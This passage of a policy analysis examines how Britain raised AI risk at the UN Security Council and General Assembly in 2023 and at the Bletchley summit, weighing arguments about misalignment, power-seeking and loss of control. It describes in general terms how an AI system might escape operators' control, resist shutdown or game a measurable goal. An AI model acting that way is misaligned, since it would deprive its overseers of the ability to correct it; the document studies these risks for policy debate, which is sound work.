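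A more generous count might also include Brazil's França Danese, who said AI could "both remake and break our societies", though he did not explain how it would break them. Adding Japan, Albania and Brazil would bring the total to six, still short of the nine votes a Council decision needs.

The United States and France limited their remarks to misuse and military AI. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the American representative, said that AI could spread disinformation, strengthen cyberattacks and worsen human rights abuses. He asked other states to endorse an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* led with his warning against using AI to censor or repress people, alongside Zhang's remark that the technology should not become a runaway horse. Nicolas de Rivière of France was worried "above all" about information warfare,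 and mentioned campaigns in the Central African Republic and Mali and those accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine.

The United States' silence on loss of control is the most striking, because the heads of leading American companies had signed the extinction statement in May. DeLaurentis mentioned President Biden's 4 May meeting with AI companies, but only to say that the companies had a responsibility to make their systems safe and trustworthy.

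### Objections to the Council as a forum

Members disagreed about whether the Council was the right forum, as Security Council Report had predicted. Only Russia rejected it outright, while Brazil and Ghana wanted to limit its role. Among the members who supported a role for the Council, the United States welcomed further discussions there, Malta saw an "anticipatory role" for it, and Switzerland wanted it to monitor AI while following the General Assembly on legal questions. Cleverly spoke before any of the objections were raised, and Britain did not speak again, so any British reply to them has to be found in his speech.

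Polyanskiy called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and complained that the British concept note gave no concrete arguments for such a link. But Woodward's note did contain concrete examples, such as disinformation that endangers peacekeepers. Polyanskiy told the Council that an AI system he had consulted agreed with Russia, but the system had listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats to peace and security. He also accused Western governments and companies of using AI to spread false stories and tolerate calls for killing Russians, which, if true, would be a reason for the Council to discuss AI.

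Cleverly's statement answers this part of the Russian objection. He said that AI "will affect the work of the Council" and gave weapons of mass destruction as one example. The Council has dealt with the spread of such weapons for decades, so a technology that makes them easier to build concerns it.

Polyanskiy's complaint about duplication is stronger. Government experts in Geneva were already discussing autonomous weapons, and a General Assembly working group was discussing information technology security. Neither group was assigned to consider whether people might lose control of a civilian AI system, so Britain could have replied that the Council was filling a gap. But Cleverly would have needed to raise loss of control to make that argument, and he had not. According to the Stimson Center, Russia was still complaining about duplication at a later Council debate.

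França Danese warned members not to "overly securitize the topic". Securitising a subject means treating it mainly as a security threat, which can give security officials more say over it and, at the UN, move it to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. He argued that AI had developed mostly as a civilian technology and that its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. He therefore considered the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, the best place for a long-term discussion. He still wanted the Council to be ready for incidents, and he called the briefing "a good start".

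The argument from civilian use is weak for frontier AI. If people lost control of a general AI system, it could well be a company's commercial model, and its civilian purpose would not reduce the danger to other countries. The argument from membership is better, because rules for AI would affect hospitals, schools and businesses everywhere, and the Council's fifteen members have little claim to write them for other countries.

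However, the Council's single briefing produced no outcome and no rules, and it clearly did not prevent wider discussion of AI at the UN. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 39 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate that September mentioned AI, compared with two mentions in 2017. ChatGPT's success probably explains more of this increase than British diplomacy does.

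Cleverly's statement only partly answers Brazil. He said Britain was building on existing multilateral work, and listed bodies such as UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the OECD, the G20 and the G7. Britain was therefore not trying to make the Council the main forum for AI. But he did not mention the General Assembly, which Brazil preferred, or the talks on the Global Digital Compact, and several of the bodies he named admit only a minority of states.

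Harold Agyeman, Ghana's ambassador, said that writing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because every UN member had an equal stake and the technology would be difficult to limit without global consensus. He also worried that terrorist groups in Africa might be experimenting with AI and drones.

His argument holds better for some kinds of AI than for others. An armed group can buy a drone or download a small model almost anywhere, so controlling those requires the cooperation of nearly every government. But in 2023 only a few companies in a few countries could train a frontier model. An agreement among those countries might have covered most of the risk of losing control of one, until training became cheaper or companies released such models for anyone to copy. Other states would still have had no say over a danger they shared. Cleverly promised to involve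 "the widest coalition of international actors", but Britain had chosen a format in which most UN members could not speak.

When Zhang attacked "exclusive small clubs", he was almost certainly criticising American technology policy rather than the meeting. In his own English text, he accuses "a certain developed country" of obstructing the technological development of others, which the UN's English record gives as "certain developed countries". In the Chinese record he also rejects 小院高墙, or "small yard, high fence", a phrase that American officials use for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. The UN's translators rendered this as a second mention of "exclusive clubs", which hid the reference.

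Zhang did not criticize the Council itself. He suggested that it study the use of AI in conflicts, and reminded members that China had held an informal meeting in 2021. His criticism did not apply to the British summit in November, because Britain did not limit invitations to its allies. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration.

### Guterres's warning and his proposal for a UN agency

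The count leaves out António Guterres, the secretary-general, because he does not represent a member state. He gave existential risk more weight than Cleverly did. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that doing nothing about these risks would be a failure of duty to present and future generations. He listed malfunctions and accidents separately from malicious use, but most of his examples concerned misuse, and he did not explain how people might lose control of AI. Still, he treated the developers' warning as a reason to act, whereas the British diplomats had only reported a similar warning in their concept note.

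His remedy was a new UN body to support the governance of AI. He said that some member states had already called for one, and he named three existing organisations as models, though they do very different jobs:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common technical standards for flying.
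- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses scientific research and cannot make anyone act on it.

A body like the climate panel could tell governments what scientists know about loss of control. Checking whether developers were keeping to agreed limits would require something closer to the atomic agency. Guterres wanted the new body to gather expertise, help countries benefit from AI and run "mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which combines elements of all three.

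Guterres had already described one difficulty with the nuclear model. Unlike nuclear material, he said, AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and powerful models were already widely available. Inspectors cannot reliably count the copies of a program the way they can weigh uranium. Inspecting the large computing centres where companies train frontier models would be more practical, though Guterres did not suggest this. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board to report on the options by the end of 2023.

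No Council member endorsed the new body. Zhang said that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, and Gabon wanted a UN regulatory framework with "appropriate control mechanisms". Ecuador and Ghana spoke favourably of Guterres's forthcoming policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, in which he was to call for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control. Polyanskiy said that Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI". China moved closer to Guterres's position later that year. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Wasil and Durgin quote, it supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI.

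Britain did not take up Guterres's idea of a UN agency either. Cleverly called for "global governance of transformative technologies", but he proposed no agency and thanked Guterres without commenting on his proposal. PassBlue's headline, which had Britain "angling for global oversight of AI through the UN", therefore fits Guterres's plan better than Britain's. Massoud, in *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*, reported Cleverly's call for a broad alliance and then Guterres's call for a UN body, without remarking on the large difference between them. Britain was offering a summit and would choose the guests, while a UN agency would probably have given every member state a claim to take part.

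### What thanking the chair shows

Of the fourteen members, all but Brazil, France and Russia thanked Britain, praised its initiative or at least welcomed Cleverly as chair. Such courtesies are customary at the Council and are weak evidence of what a government thought of the meeting. Agyeman thanked Britain and then argued that the wider UN membership should write the principles for AI. De Rivière thanked only Guterres and the two experts, although France had no objection to the forum.

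Some members did more than say thank you. Pascale Baeriswyl of Switzerland said she was grateful to Britain because the Council had to counter the risks AI posed to peace. Takei called the meeting "a good beginning for future global discussions". Both welcomed the discussion, but neither committed their government to a British policy.

The other members took up little that was specifically British. Only two referred to the concept note. Mozambique's Gonçalves agreed with its claim that AI could transform societies, and Russia's Polyanskiy attacked it. None of the fourteen adopted Cleverly's four principles or mentioned the AI safety summit he had just announced. Instead, Japan promoted the G7's Hiroshima process, Switzerland the AI for Good summit that it had helped organise in Geneva, and the United States its own declaration on military AI.

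## Oliver Dowden's speech to the General Assembly: the argument about losing control

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, raised the risk of losing control of AI before all 193 member states in the general debate on the evening of 22 September 2023. Cleverly had not mentioned this risk at the Security Council in July. Dowden spoke for a few minutes about the disasters in Morocco and Libya and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then devoted the rest of his speech to AI.

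### The argument step by step

Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, began with the benefits. He said AI could raise crop yields, detect pandemics and help with "every single challenge" that governments had discussed that week. He then turned to the risks of frontier AI. In logical order, which differs slightly from the order in which he spoke, his argument runs:

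1. The people who make frontier AI do not know how it works. They cannot explain what it does or predict what it will do.
2. The companies' "stated aim" is superintelligence, and some of the people working on it think it is only a few years away.
3. The main risks are therefore "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". The most serious possibilities include "losing control of the machines themselves".
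4. Nobody can halt development, because companies and countries are racing each other.
5. Governments must therefore build safeguards while the technology develops, and must evaluate the models themselves instead of trusting the companies.

Dowden did not define any of the three risks. English coroners use "misadventure" for an accidental death after someone knowingly took a risk, but he presumably meant accidents in general. His examples were all of misuse: teenagers hacking bank accounts, terrorists attacking government systems, criminals deceiving voters with deepfakes, and states suppressing their own people. He gave no example of misalignment and did not describe how people might lose control.

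### From unpredictability to loss of control

Dowden attributed to "many" the claim that developers do not understand their own systems, which was hardly controversial. Jack Clark of Anthropic had told the Security Council much the same in July. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March, stated that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest systems. Dowden's version covers understanding and prediction but leaves out control. The letter treated the lack of reliable control as a present fact, whereas Dowden presented it as a future danger, so he needed to argue that control could be lost.

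Dowden uses the word "therefore" to move from the claim about unpredictability to the risks, and the inference is stronger for some risks than for others. Accidents follow from unpredictability, because an operator who cannot predict what a system will do cannot rule them out. Misuse does not, since a criminal would prefer a tool that reliably follows instructions. The link to misalignment is less direct. If developers cannot see why a model acts as it does, they may fail to notice that it has the wrong aims, but this does not cause it to have them.

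An AI system would escape its operators' control only if it acted against their wishes and was capable enough to keep them from correcting it. A lack of understanding is not enough. Scientists still do not fully understand how some anaesthetics work, yet nobody fears losing control of one, because it has no aims and the anaesthetist can stop giving it. Dowden addressed capability by speaking of superintelligence and of "agentic" frontier AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many actions without a person directing each one. But he gave no reason to expect that such systems would have aims that conflict with their operators' wishes.

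Dowden could have added one sentence explaining why some researchers think developers might lose control of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that an advanced system will do what its developers literally ask, which may differ from what they want. Developers have to turn their goal into something measurable, and a capable system may satisfy the measure in a way that defeats the goal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues put this argument to some of the 2,778 AI researchers they surveyed in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and 54% of those asked called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

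The same survey suggests that researchers found power-seeking the most doubtful part of Dowden's case. Most shared his view that AI is unpredictable: 82% thought it likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% that some would often surprise people. Only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. But of the eleven traits in the survey, "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer fell below an even chance, though that could still mean a large risk. It is also the trait that matters most for loss of control, since a system that seeks power has a motive to resist being switched off.

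Dowden slightly overstated what the companies were aiming for. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the stated goal of many laboratories as artificial general intelligence, which would match the best humans at almost any task. Superintelligence would go well beyond that. Artificial general intelligence could lead to superintelligence if AI took over AI research and improved itself, but the researchers in the survey were divided on this. Their median estimates were about an even chance that the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct, and only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of matching them.

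Their combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. "A few years away" was therefore a minority view, and Dowden was careful to attribute it to "some of the people working on this".

Dowden's conclusion does not depend on superintelligence. A system could escape control if it were better than its operators at the relevant skills, such as hacking and deception, even if it were worse at everything else.

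### Why Dowden rejected a pause

Dowden said that, despite "the entreaties we saw from some experts earlier in the year", he did not believe "we can hold back the tide". He was almost certainly referring to the open letter that called for a pause in AI training. Its signatories wanted the pause to last at least six months, to be public and verifiable, and to cover all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies did not quickly agree to one. More than 30,000 people had signed by September. According to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the six months ended on 22 September, the day of Dowden's speech.

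Dowden argued against a pause on the grounds of competition, saying that "the starting gun has been fired" and that companies and countries would push ahead as fast as they could. That is a good objection to one company stopping alone, but the signatories had asked for a joint pause, with governments stepping in if companies did not act. Dowden was speaking to the governments that could have imposed it. To answer the signatories, he needed to show that states could not agree on a pause or could not check each other's compliance, but he showed neither.

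BCS, the British professional body for computing, called a pause unrealistic because some countries and organisations would ignore it, and bad actors would gain an advantage.

Supporters of the pause had several replies:

- **Rivals would not catch up.** The Future of Life Institute argued in March that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they may be unable to control. The first point holds for six months but weakens as a pause gets longer, and the letter said "at least".
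- **Scientists had stopped before.** In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they agreed safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. That shows a field can restrain itself, though the biologists faced far less commercial pressure than AI companies did in 2023.
- **Governments could check.** Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that only a few companies make the specialised chips and that the largest computing centres are visible from space. He also thought the Chinese Communist Party had its own reason to stop a Chinese company from building something that could overthrow it.

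Tegmark made these last points in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, published some hours before the speech on the same day. He addressed the same claim as Dowden, though not in reply to him. He complained of a "disturbing defeatism" among people who called superintelligence inevitable, and compared this to persuading a country that it is bound to lose a war.

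Aguirre (2024), the institute's director, argued in *The Pause Letter* that narrower, controllable systems could deliver better healthcare and scientific discoveries. This applies to the benefits Dowden listed, since improving crop yields, for example, does not require a superintelligence.

Dowden's claim was accurate as a forecast. The companies did not pause, and by Aguirre's account they sped up. Tegmark had never expected an immediate pause and said his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing one. But a minister who predicts that governments will not stop something is partly predicting his own government's choices, and his prediction makes a pause less likely.

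Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Dowden was therefore not overruling a majority of researchers either.

However, he was overruling some of his own government's advisers. Later in the speech he praised the Frontier AI Taskforce for recruiting Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists. Bengio and Hogarth, the taskforce's head, had both signed the pause letter, and the institute's staff had consulted Bengio when they wrote it.

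### How much of a consensus was there?

Dowden expected some listeners to dismiss his warnings as "sensationalist" or science fiction. To answer them, he read out the statement on extinction risk that the heads of the three leading companies had signed in May. He called it an "expert consensus" and said governments would endanger their citizens by ignoring it.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dowden correctly said that "hundreds" had signed it. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that it had more than 350 signatories when it was released. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Martin Hellman, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, were among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction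 Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

The center wanted to "open up discussion" and publicize that a growing number of experts took extreme risks seriously. The list of names supports that claim well, but it doesn't show what share of experts agreed, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign. The statement also gives no probability, date or cause. A biologist who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it without believing that anyone would lose control of a machine. Dowden was defending his warnings about biosecurity and cyberattacks as well as his warning about losing control, and the statement only partly supports the warning about control.

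On the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that it was not. They accepted that recent advances might have made a rogue AI more likely. But they thought that any harm a rogue AI could do would come much sooner from a "rogue human" using AI, and that inequality and the abuse of power were more urgent. They also distrusted the company heads who had signed, because rules against future rogue systems could strengthen the companies that already led the field. Their objection is mainly about priorities, so it does little to weaken the claim that loss of control is possible. It does contradict the claim that experts agreed on making the prevention of extinction a global priority.

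In Britain, more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS telling the government and industry that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity". BCS published it on Tuesday 18 July (Fortune, 2023), the day Cleverly chaired the Security Council. The letter had nearly four times as many signatures as the extinction statement had at its release. But BCS opened it to company founders, charity leaders and many others outside AI research, so it is weak evidence of what specialists thought.

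Better evidence of disagreement comes from within the field. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, criticised the attention given to a rogue superintelligence. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Yann LeCun put the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero and Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists different estimates even for the two taskforce members Dowden named, 46% for Paul Christiano and 20% for Bengio. Such figures are hard to compare because people mean different things by catastrophe and often set no time limit.

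The survey by Grace and colleagues is the best guide to AI researchers' opinions at the time of the speech. They asked some researchers how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10%. Others answered a broader question, about future AI advances causing the same outcome for any reason, and their median was 5%. The wording affected the answers, since the broader question includes loss of control and should have produced an estimate at least as high. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

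AI researchers also have no special skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. When survey respondents estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, their combined answer was 17 years. It was 34 years when they estimated the probability for a given number of years instead.

Dowden would have been more accurate had he said that most AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, even though 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. He could have said nearly as much at the time, because the 2022 edition of the survey had already produced the same medians of 5% and 10%. That would have been enough for his purpose, since a government does not need a consensus that a disaster will happen before it prepares for one, and 70% of the researchers wanted society to give AI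 safety research a higher priority. The argument about priorities has continued. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, still puts other harms from AI first.

### What changed between July and September

Dowden went well beyond both British texts of July:

| | Woodward's concept note, July | Cleverly, July | Dowden, September |
|---|---|---|---|
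| Loss of control | Absent | Absent | "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves" |
| Misalignment | Absent | Absent | "misalignment with human objectives" |
| Predictability | Absent | AI should be "safe and predictable by design" | Developers "cannot predict" what AI will do |
| Danger to humanity | Experts warn that future AI could "endanger humanity" | Companies should help "minimise the risks to humanity" | Ministers should heed an "expert consensus" on extinction |

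Cleverly had listed predictability as a quality that AI ought to have, and Dowden told the Assembly that frontier AI lacked it. But Dowden gave loss of control only a single phrase in his speech, after biosecurity and cyberattacks.

One documented reason for the change is that Dowden had a more specific agenda to announce. Cleverly had described the November summit only in general terms. In late September, six weeks beforehand, Dowden listed what Britain wanted the summit to examine, and he used the phrase in that list. New expert warnings do not explain the change, because the pause letter and the extinction statement both came out before July.

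Other explanations are inference. Unlike Cleverly, Dowden was speaking in the general debate and did not have to keep to the Security Council's concerns. But the setting can't be the whole reason, since Guterres and Yi Zeng both raised existential risk at Cleverly's meeting. Dowden was also a close ally of Sunak, and he told the Assembly that the prime minister had put AI safety "at the forefront of his ambitions". The approaching summit may have mattered most. Britain needed a subject that justified another meeting, because the UN, the G7 and others were already discussing disinformation and cyberattacks, and no other forum had made loss of control its focus.

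### The remedy

Dowden said that governments usually regulate a technology after it has arrived, but that with AI they had to develop safeguards "in a parallel process with the technological progress". He did not say what the rules should require, and Britain was not proposing new law at home. He suggested that governments meet more than once a year and test the models with the help of independent researchers.

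Dowden said that tech companies "must not mark their own homework". He added that only nation states could give reassurance on the most serious questions of national security, according to the text filed with the United Nations (the sentence is garbled on the British government's website). He offered the taskforce as a model. It was building the capacity for external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to see what harm they can make it do, and he hoped it would become a permanent institution "with an international offer".

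This kind of testing is better for assessing misuse than loss of control. A tester can ask a model for help with a weapon and see whether it complies. But Dowden had just said that a system's own makers could not predict what it would do, and outside testers have the same problem and less information. They cannot show that a system has no dangerous behaviour beyond what they find. Clark had warned the Council in July about problems that appear only after release.

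Dowden also did not say what should happen if a model failed. He praised the companies' voluntary safety commitments, and he had ruled out holding development back. Tegmark told Albergotti that AI should be regulated like medicines, so that a company would have to convince officials that a system was safe before releasing it. Under Dowden's plan, governments would learn more about the danger but would gain no power to stop a release.

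The international part of Dowden's plan was a "new form of multilateralism", which he said was needed because technology companies and other non-state actors often had "country-sized influence" over AI. This suggests meetings that include both companies and governments, as the Bletchley Park summit would, but he did not say so explicitly. He said Britain would work with "like-minded allies" in the UN and through the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. China belonged to none of the last three. He also said it was important to build the capacity to test AI in "liberal, democratic countries", because openness and rules were essential to making it safe.

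That argument has some merit, because testers are more useful when they can publish bad news without fear. But if people lost control of a Chinese model, the consequences would spread beyond China, and a British laboratory without access to the model could do nothing to prevent it. Britain's policy was broader than the speech. The government had invited China to the summit over the objections of some Conservatives, though Dowden didn't mention the invitation to the Assembly. In a statement the day before the speech, Tegmark asked for a summit with no "second-tier" participants.

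Dowden asked nothing specific of the UN and proposed no UN agency, treaty or resolution, in keeping with Britain's resistance to new UN structures in the compact talks. He called AI "a bracing test for the multilateral system" and ended with an appeal to be "truly" the United Nations, but he did not mention Secretary-General Guterres's advisory board. He also said that governments might not yet know "the fora in which we must determine" the risks, although Guterres had offered the UN as host for that discussion three days earlier.

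### The reception

Sunak's absence drew attention away from the message. Wingate (2023), in *AI advances outstripping global regulation, Oliver Dowden to warn at UN*, reported that Sunak blamed a busy diary and that critics accused him of snubbing the gathering. He was asking other leaders to travel to Britain for an AI summit six weeks later, but had sent his deputy to make the case at the UN.

Journalists took different things from the speech. Daly (2023), in *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines*, made the warning his main point and wrote that Dowden had laid out a "dystopian future". That goes too far, since Dowden had not described one. The Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) presented the speech as a British bid for leadership, alongside the European Union's work on AI rules and the UN's planned advisory board. It mentioned deepfakes and cyberattacks but not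 loss of control or extinction. UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* did mention loss of control, but listed it with hacking and deepfakes as an example of misuse, although Dowden had tried to distinguish it from misuse.

No government appears to have answered Dowden directly, but the general debate is a series of prepared speeches, so the lack of replies is weak evidence of what other states thought. Diplo's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), a survey of the debate compiled by staff and AI tools at an organisation that trains diplomats, groups Britain with three other countries under the heading of existential threat. Israel came closest to Dowden's argument, warning that self-taught machines "could eventually control humans instead of the other way around". Malta's prime minister said it could seem that society had lost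 control and that technology was in charge, but his remark was more about modern life than frontier AI. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines listed AI with climate change and nuclear weapons as existential threats that the world was neglecting.

Diplo also lists fifteen other countries as supporting new forms of multilateralism or joint action on AI. The category is broad, and several of these countries wanted more from the UN than Britain did. South Korea and the Holy See, a UN observer, backed a new international organisation for AI, and Spain offered to host one. China and France spoke before Dowden, and neither addressed digital issues.

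## The Bletchley summit: an agreement made outside the UN and its links back

Six weeks after Dowden's speech, Britain secured its first agreed text on the dangers of frontier AI, outside the United Nations. The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain chose the subject and the guests, whereas in a General Assembly negotiation every member state has a seat and delegations bargain over the subject as well as the wording. The governments present agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, so officials had presumably settled most of the text before ministers arrived.

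### The guests and the signatories

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) explains how Britain chose its guests. It wanted a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society groups "who have already done thinking in this area", and it planned for about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) gives the size of the historic venue as another reason for the limit. About 150 people attended.

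Officials limited the agenda to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Neither Cleverly nor Dowden had ranked loss of control that high. The officials described it as a risk from systems that people would want "aligned with our values and intentions", a vague description, but one that links loss of control to misalignment. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national policy, although disinformation was the danger Cleverly had been most certain about in July.

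Thirty countries, including Britain, were invited to the summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice about the advisers to the summit's scientific report. Twenty-eight of them signed the Declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand was on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees but did not join the Declaration until October 2024, and Mexico is not among the signatories. The United Nations, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, were also on the guest list but did not sign.

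The signatories came disproportionately from the Western group, one of five regional groups the UN uses for elections. Thirteen belong to it, if the United States counts as a member, and nine belong to the Asia-Pacific group. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only signatories among Africa's 54 UN members, Brazil and Chile the only ones among the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean, and Ukraine the only one among the 23 in the Eastern European group. The list of signatories looks much less narrow by population. Scully (2023), in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, told Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's people and of its economy. China and India account for much of that.

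Eight of the fifteen Security Council members of July 2023 signed the Bletchley Declaration: Brazil, Britain, China, France, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Albania, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Malta, Mozambique and Russia did not, though Malta belongs to the European Union, which did. A Council decision needs nine votes, and Russia could have vetoed a resolution even if it had enough support.

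Of the three members that had clearly raised loss of control at the Council, only China was at Bletchley. Britain had not invited Mozambique, whose deputy foreign minister had given the fullest account of the danger, or Ecuador, whose ambassador had named the alignment problem. Britain evidently did not treat speaking about the risk at the UN as having "already done thinking in this area". Brazil, France, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had not clearly raised the risk in July, but all five signed a text at Bletchley that covers it.

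### What the signatories accepted

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) deals with frontier AI mainly in one paragraph of six sentences. The paragraph before it covers bias, privacy, human rights and deceptive content, which the signatories call "critically important", even though Britain had wanted to leave most of these issues to other forums.

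The first of the six sentences defines the frontier. It keeps the British wording about highly capable general-purpose models and adds narrow AI with harmful capabilities, so a specialised protein-design program would count if it could do enough harm.

The signatories accept in the second sentence that substantial risks "may arise" from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is the closest they come to mentioning loss of control, but the phrase is weaker, because an "issue of control" could be a system that briefly ignores an instruction. They do separate control from misuse, and they trace the problem to misalignment, which Dowden had mentioned without explaining. They don't say whose intent counts, so a Chinese official could read "human intent" as the government's and an American official could read it as the customer's.

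In the third sentence, the signatories say the risks exist "in part" because the models' capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This qualified claim is easier to defend than Dowden's direct inference from unpredictability to danger.

They then say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of risks such as disinformation. Neither this passage nor Woodward's concept note gives an example of a system escaping its operators' control.

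The fifth sentence makes the strongest claim, that the models' most significant capabilities have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". In July, British diplomats had only reported that experts feared for humanity, but now 28 governments were stating their own view, which covered existing models as well as later ones. "Unintentional" harm could include a laboratory accident or a failed power grid as well as loss of control, so a government could sign without believing that AI might escape human control. Read with the second sentence, though, the word most naturally includes problems of control.

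In the last sentence, the signatories describe understanding these risks and the possible responses as "especially urgent". Elsewhere they promise to develop a shared scientific understanding of the risks and their own risk-based policies, which may differ with "national circumstances". They encourage developers to be open about how they will prevent "misuse and issues of control". They set no limits on development and create no duty to regulate. The text does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence", so the signatories did not adopt Dowden's "expert consensus" on extinction.

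The Bletchley Declaration mentions the United Nations by name once, in a reference to the Sustainable Development Goals. Elsewhere it uses the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" four times, once with future AI safety summits as the only example. This general wording let a government sign whether it preferred to work through the UN or the G7.

### What Britain recorded in its own name

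Britain used plainer language in documents that nobody else had to sign. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that participants found misuse, "loss of control" and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, though some thought threats to democracy, human rights and equality were just as urgent. The summary does not commit the other participants, and as the host's account it may reflect what Britain wanted to hear as well as what it heard.

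Participants in the discussion of loss of control were less certain than that summary suggests. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the discussion, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the main points. Participants thought existing systems were fairly easy to control because they needed prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the physical world. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight. They also thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

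Even so, participants at the UK government's summit suggested that governments might restrict some frontier development, or "potentially even" pause it, while research caught up. Dowden had dismissed a pause at the General Assembly six weeks earlier. The day after the participants' discussion, he chaired a session on priorities up to 2028. The points the UK government published from that session cover opportunities, public trust and skills, but not loss of control.

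### Guterres's speech and the complaint about legitimacy

António Guterres spoke at Bletchley on the second day and described the danger more directly than the signatories had. He said companies had released powerful models with little thought for safety, and each release increased the risk "that people could lose control" of the technology. *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (Guterres, 2023) lists this risk separately from use by criminals and terrorists. Guterres also saw broad agreement that AI should be "capable of being shut down". UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023), which Global Issues reprinted, leaves out his remark about losing control. Its headline is also stronger than the speech, in which he said a lack of global oversight risked "incoherence and gaps".

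He spent most of his speech arguing for the UN. He wanted rules for AI to rest on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UK had selected the audience, and he told them, fairly pointedly, that the UN advisory body on AI had members from every region so that one country or group of countries "cannot dominate". He had launched that body the week before.

Guterres and Sunak agreed that the summit, though not answerable to the UN, could supply it with evidence. Guterres said the British scientific report could help inform the advisory body, whose recommendations would feed into the Global Digital Compact. Sunak, who met him that day, also expected the body to draw on the report and the summit's discussions, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023).

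Some of the guests also wanted wider participation. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reports that Van Huffelen, a Dutch minister whose government signed the Declaration, called for more voices from the Global South. One academic whose reaction the University of Oxford published called Bletchley "a good start" but wanted to keep the conversation from being "captured by the existing tech giants". Half of the 40 industry bodies on the guest list had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

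The UN's advisers later examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. They found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. The UN report *Governing AI for Humanity* treats this as a failure of representation.

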